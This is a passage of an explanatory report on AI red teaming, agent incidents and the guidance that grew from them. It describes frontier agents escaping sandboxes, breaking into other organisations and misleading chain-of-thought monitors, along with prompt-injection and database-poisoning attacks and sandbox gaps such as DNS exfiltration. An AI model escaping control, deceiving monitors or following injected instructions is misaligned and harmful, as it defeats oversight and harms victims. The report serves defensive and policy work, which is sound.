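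Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested its new chain-of-thought monitors on the three main cases, the monitors missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught all of these behaviours. The missed case is a reason for caution about OpenAI's claim that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but during the investigation OpenAI used hindsight from the incident to improve what its monitors recognise, so a test on the same incident probably overstates how well they work. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had then stopped the run.

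### What the two companies changed

Both companies paused some of their work and rebuilt the conditions for testing:

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | High-risk code runs in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control | Sandboxes have no internet access by default, and staff check this before every evaluation |
| Monitoring | Chain-of-thought monitors cover all training and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools | A classifier blocks attempts to probe or leave the test environment before they run |
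| Response | Responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | The classifier ends the task and alerts a person |
| Task design | Training rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping | Evaluators confirm that each task has a solution and state what the model may attack |

OpenAI's 30-minute rule most directly addresses the failure on 27 June, when staff let the run continue because they were uncertain. Under the rule, staff who are uncertain should stop the run. The company is also defining who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. Other measures were still plans in August, including software to halt any evaluation across the company and red teaming by agents that continuously test the isolation.

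Anthropic's rules also apply to outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Before an evaluation, the tester should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. The prompt should give boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because these still apply if the sandbox turns out to have a connection. If the prompt instead says that the model has no internet access, and this is false, as it was in all four cases, the model may take the open connection for part of the exercise.

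There is some evidence that newer models behave better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic calls the lower rate concerning and is unsure how well a simulation predicts behaviour on real systems. It has added these cases to its pre-release tests, but concedes that its earlier testing "did not anticipate them" and that other gaps probably remain. METR has agreed to investigate, initially for eight weeks, with access to records from outside the period of the incidents.

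In September 2026, IT-Online reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an agent that browses the web and uses applications by itself, because of safety concerns. OpenAI also issued initial guidelines for training its most advanced models, covering approvals, pauses, audits, escalation and the ability to roll back.

Few companies train such models, but any company that follows Fabian's advice and builds an attacking agent takes on a smaller version of the same risk. NVIDIA puts red team runs in its most dangerous category of agent work, which calls for the strongest isolation, communications blocked by default and automatic quarantine. If such an agent needs access to live systems, NVIDIA wants that access to be narrower than an ordinary agent's. For the email assistant, this means attacking a copy with invented mailboxes on a mail server that can't deliver externally, so that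 a hidden instruction that works in the test sends an invented contract to a made-up accountant.

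## 2023 to 2026: how other organisations use the guidance

A red team's advice often reaches other companies second-hand, through a course, a how-to article, a consultant or an official checklist. Somebody rewrites it at each step, which may make it easier to use but may also introduce errors.

### From a blog post to a training module

Microsoft published its five lessons in August 2023. Trade outlets such as SecurityWeek summarised them for security staff, and Microsoft later built a training module around them. The module mentions the Phi-3 models of 2024, so Microsoft wrote or revised it months after the post.

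The module's lesson on defence is less accurate than the 2023 post it rewrites. The post listed three separate measures: classifiers, the system prompt and limits on conversational drift. The module still mentions the system prompt, but it describes classifiers as also guiding the application and limiting drift. A student could conclude that a good classifier will stop a long chat from going wrong, but Microsoft's remedy for Bing was to cap the number of turns.

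The module also leaves out tools and permissions, so someone who had learned only from this page would test the email assistant's text but might never check who it can send email to.

### From NVIDIA's findings to settings

NVIDIA published its list of four recurring faults in agents on 30 July 2026. Fifteen days later, *5 Infrastructure Controls for Securing AI Agents* (Munirathnam, 2026) turned the advice into settings engineers can paste into a system.

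Munirathnam's settings supply much of the detail that NVIDIA left to the reader. For example, NVIDIA recommends giving an agent only the permissions of the person using it, and Munirathnam prints the request that does this. The agent exchanges the user's login token for a short-lived one that works on a single system and only allows reading and commenting on issues. His sample code for GitHub issues a token that expires after 300 seconds, and cancels it earlier if the job finishes first. He also blocks an internal address from which programs on cloud servers can obtain credentials, a step NVIDIA's post doesn't mention.

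Munirathnam's best addition is a set of six tests to run on every release. In one, the tester calls the agent without a login. In the others, the tester asks it to edit its own instruction file, visit an unapproved website, print its environment, request the cloud credentials, and install a package from an outside address. He recommends repeating the tests over several turns of conversation, since an attack rarely succeeds with a single message.

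Two of the samples have gaps. Munirathnam wants the noexec setting, which stops programs from running out of a folder, on every folder the agent can write to. His sample command applies it to the temporary folder but not to the workspace, where the agent does its work. Unless the host machine's disk already has that setting, the agent can save a program in the workspace and run it. His sample network rule lets the agent look up domain names through the local name server. An attacker can get the agent to look up a name that contains a stolen password, and the name server may pass that lookup to the attacker's server. None of the six tests would reveal either gap.

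Munirathnam also leaves out some of NVIDIA's caution. NVIDIA lists recent models as a control because they can be harder to manipulate. Munirathnam omits this control and writes that prompt-based guardrails do not hinder a determined attacker at all. The priority is still right, but a reader might switch off a second model that would have stopped some attacks.

### Milliman's travel assistant

Milliman, an actuarial and consulting firm, tried a shared framework on its own agent. The firm's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes a fictional assistant for holidays in Cornwall, in southwest England, that answers questions, searches a hotel database and makes bookings. Its main protection was a system prompt instructing it to refuse other subjects. DeepKeep, an Israeli security company, attacked the assistant without access to its code. An attacking agent carried out most of the attacks, and researchers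 ran the trickier conversations by hand.

Milliman classified the results with the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. The categories run from ASI01, "agent goal hijack", to ASI10, "rogue agents". In Milliman's example of ASI06, "memory and context poisoning", the owner of a hotel in Newquay adds a false safety notice to his own database entry, claiming that the other hotels' licences have been suspended. When a customer later asks for a room, the assistant repeats the notice as fact and offers only his hotel. The customer's question contains nothing that a filter would flag.

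DeepKeep's testers reported nine findings. They persuaded the assistant to insert false records, add a column to the hotel database and grant a free night after a story of personal hardship. Milliman says in its summary that the guardrail failed across "virtually the entire OWASP taxonomy", but the table of findings uses only six of the ten categories, and some findings fit their categories loosely. The table lists an invented horror story about tourists under rogue agents, and writing Python on request under "unexpected code execution", although it doesn't show that any of the code ran. The unused categories include supply chain faults and insecure messages between agents, which would be hard to examine with access only to the chat.

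DeepKeep also supplied the firewall that Milliman tried afterwards. It blocked 94 percent of attacks and 4 percent of legitimate requests. Milliman doesn't give the number of attacks or say whether anyone adapted them to the firewall. If each attempt independently has a 6 percent chance of getting through, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding within 12 attempts. The firewall checked only the user's messages, so it would not have checked the hotel owner's notice.

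Some of the repairs need no AI. For example, a database account without permission to change tables would have stopped the testers from adding the column, however persuasive they were. Milliman does recommend checking every tool call, and cites Microsoft's advice on layered defence for agents. A company that can hire testers could copy the exercise, but the assistant had no real customers, so the paper can't show that the framework made a product in use safer.

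### Official advice and binding law

OWASP's list overlaps with Microsoft's agent taxonomy, but the dates don't always support crediting Microsoft's red team with the shared ideas. OWASP published its list in December 2025 with "agent goal hijack" in first place. Microsoft added "goal hijacking" to its taxonomy six months later, so if either borrowed the term, it was probably Microsoft.

Other links to the red teams are better documented, such as the 2020 matrix behind MITRE ATLAS and NIST's mention of PyRIT and garak. ATLAS has since added techniques for attacking agents. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), the company and NIST will develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, based partly on the AI Red Team's research and tools. This could give other companies tests they can reproduce, which the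 red team's case studies mostly don't provide.

Nearly all of the official material is advice:

| Document | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Reference work | Names for attackers' goals and techniques, with case studies |
| OWASP's red teaming guide (January 2025) | Advice | Tests of the model, the application, the surrounding systems and behaviour in use |
| OWASP's list of agent risks (2026 edition) | Advice | Ten categories to check |
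| NIST's generative AI profile (July 2024) | Advice | Twelve risks, with suggested actions that include red teaming by experts, the public or both |
| CISA and allied agencies on agents (2026) | Advice | Careful adoption, without broad access to sensitive data or critical systems |
| NIST, NSA and CISA on agent incidents (October 2026) | Advice | Ten practices for training and evaluation |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | Adversarial testing and incident reports for the most powerful general-purpose models |
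| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Voluntary | Detailed steps by which a company can show that it meets the Act's duties |

CISA, the US agency that helps protect networks and infrastructure, issued advice on AI agents with the National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The advice, which TechTarget's *News brief* covers, reaches the same conclusion about access as NVIDIA's red team, but agreement alone doesn't show that the agencies drew on NVIDIA's work.

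Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. These providers must carry out adversarial testing, document it and report serious incidents. A firm that only rents such a model for an email assistant doesn't normally take on these duties. A provider that doesn't sign the code of practice must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The code is more specific than the Act about timing and sets a deadline of two to 15 days for a first incident report, depending on the harm.

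### Rogue agents and hijacked agents

The ten practices of October 2026 respond to the kind of incident that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that their title refers to "super intelligence" because an executive order had told US agencies to use that term for AI.

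The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* highlights the word "uninstructed". The agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker's hidden text caused it. An agent that breaks into another company to find test answers has caused a control incident, but an email assistant that sends a contract to a stranger because of hidden white text has not.

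The distinction makes sense for choosing a repair, since one company has to change how an agent pursues its task and the other has to limit what outsiders can make it do. It is harder to apply during an emergency, because staff who see an agent uploading files may not know for days whether it read a malicious instruction. In both cases, they first have to stop the agent and save the evidence.

Several of the practices match failures in the July incidents. The agencies advise operators to plant decoys ("canaries") that reveal an escape, keep agents away from the monitoring logs, and assume that agents will find misconfigurations. Before a restart, operators should rebuild from verified copies and replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it. A replay might not have been enough for OpenAI, whose agents got out again by a different route within about a day. The agencies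 also advise red-teaming the controls beforehand. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes their condition that AI systems should do this red-teaming only where stray actions could not harm critical systems.

It isn't clear how much of this came from the companies' red teams. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices draw on established incident-handling guidance and NIST's experience testing models, and that an industry group on agent containment gave feedback.

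Parnes (2026), who co-founded a security company, objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies ask operators to notify every organisation whose systems an agent compromised and to share timelines and transcripts with that organisation's response team. But operators can warn victims only after they have noticed something themselves. Anthropic's first cases went unnoticed for months by both the operator and the victims, so the objection has some merit.

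Companies also need guidance on responding to incidents, such as a hijacked assistant. *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, includes sample playbooks for poisoned training data and prompt injection. NIST plans official guidance as well. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a revision of NIST's main incident-response document that may have two parts, one on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and one on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

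### Alliances and products

Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, announced in July 2026, mainly brings knowledge into the company. Siva Kumar describes unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, and a network of specialists who will join red teaming where Microsoft's own staff lack the language or expertise. The gifts let the researchers choose their own questions, so their results may help everyone. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, which would pay a researcher for only a fraction of a year. Siva Kumar doesn't say whether Microsoft will publish what the specialists find in its products.

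NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced in September, turns the red team's advice into software and hardware. IT-Online describes two main parts. OpenShell runs outside the model and limits what an agent can do. Sentry watches the agent from a separate processor and can quarantine it within milliseconds. The announcement lists more than 100 organisations "working with" the technology. SAP is building OpenShell into one of its products, but the announcement doesn't explain how many of the others are using the technology. OpenShell is open source, and developers can extend it to other manufacturers' chips. Sentry runs on NVIDIA's chips, so NVIDIA also sells hardware when companies adopt the whole platform.

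The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, runs a more private channel. In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, the Forum says the channel carries information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The channel is not used for mandatory reporting to governments. Privacy suits details that would help an attacker, but a company that only rents a model benefits indirectly at best, when its supplier fixes a problem.

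### A common form for incidents

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an NVIDIA-initiated group of more than 120 organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. According to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, SAFE would confidentially collect information on incidents and near misses and publish recommendations based on it. Alliance members also offer tools, including Microsoft's PyRIT, RAMPART and Clarity.

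Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out the draft duties. Members would report an agent that gets into another organisation's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a first report within four business days. A public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an account of the repairs within 90 days. Companies would have to report even if the agent believed it was in a simulation, so the rule would cover Anthropic's cases.

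The Forum warns in its slides against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. SAFE partly avoids this problem by asking for a short report first and details later. But a reporting deadline wouldn't have solved OpenAI's main problem, which was that staff didn't recognise the importance of early warnings. Reports of near misses from other companies might have helped them recognise it.

Such reports need a common format. Two founders of AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 security standard for agents, argue in SC Media that each record should cover what the agent was doing, what went wrong, which safeguards failed and the consequences. Investigators should also keep copies of outside material, because a malicious web page may change or vanish before anyone examines it. AIUC would benefit from wider use of standards, but participants in NIST's workshop also asked for common formats,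 according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

For the stolen contract, such a record would include the stranger's email with its hidden paragraph, the versions of the model and system prompt, the searches and the outgoing message, the permissions in force, and any warnings that staff ignored. Another company could use it to rebuild the attack and try it on its own assistant. Because the record would also contain private email, somebody would have to remove names and contract terms before sharing it, while keeping the details that made the attack work.

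### Who benefits from disclosure

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the vendor, waits for a patch and then publishes. This works less well for agents. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that when a model finds and uses access it should not have had, "there's no patch to issue". He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news.

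NVIDIA favours openness. Cyber Magazine's *Inside NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Backed by Big Firms* quotes the company's warning against assuming that "secrecy alone is safety". The history of the image trick gives some support to both sides. Attackers could have used Rehberger's public description for the two years that applications remained vulnerable. But without it, developers would have had even less reason to fix the fault, and attackers might have found the fault anyway.

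A developer needs to know that the image trick exists and how to block it, but the exact wording that gets a particular model to produce the malicious link is mostly useful to attackers. People who train classifiers or write regression tests do need real examples, and these are better shared through a restricted channel than on a blog.

A company that discloses also takes a legal risk. Axios notes that SAFE has no formal safe harbour to protect a company if its own report becomes evidence against it. An NVIDIA executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but NVIDIA started the alliance, and people with objections may stay away. TechTarget reports that some companies hesitated to give the White House sensitive information about their use of AI in cybersecurity. The Forum likewise warns against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a reporting duty.

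National Law Review expects the October practices, though voluntary, to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. Its contributors advise companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve as much legal protection for the findings as possible. That may be prudent for the company, but it could delay the release of technical details that other defenders need. Anonymous reports would reduce the risk, though the details of an unusual incident may still identify the company.

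Companies that sign the EU code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test their models and publish the results, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. The promise doesn't cover a company that discloses its own failure.

### Evidence of uptake and effect

The most direct evidence on current products comes from an assessment that scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents on how exposed they were, how much damage they could do and how well their controls worked. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports that nearly all of them had the conditions for one hostile document to take them over. Assessing agents is more informative than asking executives whether they feel secure, but the researchers chose the agents and set the pass mark. A one-time assessment also can't show how many developers had read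 the red teams' advice, or whether the developers of the 11 agents that passed had followed it.

Surveys show a similar pattern, but their methods are weaker. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* covers a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, which promotes the standard. About 80 percent of organisations reported risky behaviour by agents, and 21 percent of executives said they could see everything their agents could access and do. More than 40 security executives contributed to the briefing, but the article doesn't give the sample sizes behind these percentages. In a survey by EY, which sells advice on managing AI, 64 percent of companies with annual turnover above $1 billion had lost more than $1 million to AI failures. Those failures can include bad forecasts as well as attacks, so the figure is weak evidence about security.

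Microsoft's 2020 interviews included more useful questions about knowledge and tools, but the newer surveys don't repeat those questions, so comparing the results can't show how much has changed.

None of this measures whether organisations that follow detailed technical guidance have fewer incidents. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security in March 2026 that there are not yet any large, long-term comparisons of incident rates between such organisations and those with only broad governance rules. He called the field "too nascent for that kind of controlled comparison". His lab contributed to the briefing, and he co-founded Virtue AI, which published a case study on security controls at an investment firm. His admission is more credible because he had reasons to present the evidence favourably.

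Koyejo reports benefits among early adopters, such as faster purchasing and easier audits. These are good for business but don't show that attacks fail more often. He also cites fine-tuning attacks, in which the attacker trains a model further. These got past the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 57 percent, which is a reason to distrust a model's own safeguards. The results are less relevant to the email assistant, because a stranger who sends an email can't retrain the model.

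Even a large comparison could mislead, because careful companies detect a larger share of the attacks against them. Suppose 10 attacks succeed against a company with strict controls and good logs, and it detects eight. Another company suffers 40 successful attacks and detects four. The first company would have twice as many recorded incidents, although it suffered a quarter as many successful attacks. A fair study would have to attack both companies in the same way, or introduce the controls at different times in similar departments and monitor all of them equally well.

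### A company without a red team

A 12-person firm that rents an email assistant can use much of this advice. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, told Help Net Security that platforms should provide sandboxes, short-lived credentials and logs so that customers don't have to build them. So the firm can start by choosing a product that includes them and switching off every tool it doesn't need. Ordinary security comes first here too. Milliman's paper cites McKinsey's internal AI platform, which had 22 access points that required no login, and where an attacking agent got in through a plain SQL injection.

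The firm can then go through OWASP's ten categories and cross out those that don't apply, such as messages between agents if it has only one. It can create a test mailbox containing an invented contract, send it emails with hidden instructions and check whether any data leaves the mailbox. Munirathnam's tests need some adapting for a rented product, but an office manager could try several of them by typing. Wang recommends continuous testing for agents that can reach sensitive data or live systems, and occasional checks for the rest. Koyejo would automate most of the testing and reserve human attackers for high-stakes products. In his laboratory's research, choosing attacks automatically cut computing costs by 42 to 58 percent compared with simpler methods.

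A few clean results won't prove much, because a small test can easily miss an occasional failure. The firm also can't retrain a rented model, inspect the supplier's logs or judge whether a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous. If its product would give such advice, the firm has to pay a specialist or leave the feature out.

The firm also cannot watch its assistant overnight, as a large company's security staff might, but it can set a low limit on outgoing messages and make sure somebody knows how to disconnect the mailbox. The supplier will probably learn of a new attack before the firm does, so the firm can ask, before it signs, for a contract clause specifying when the supplier must notify it of an incident. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's workshop wanted contracts to include such clauses.
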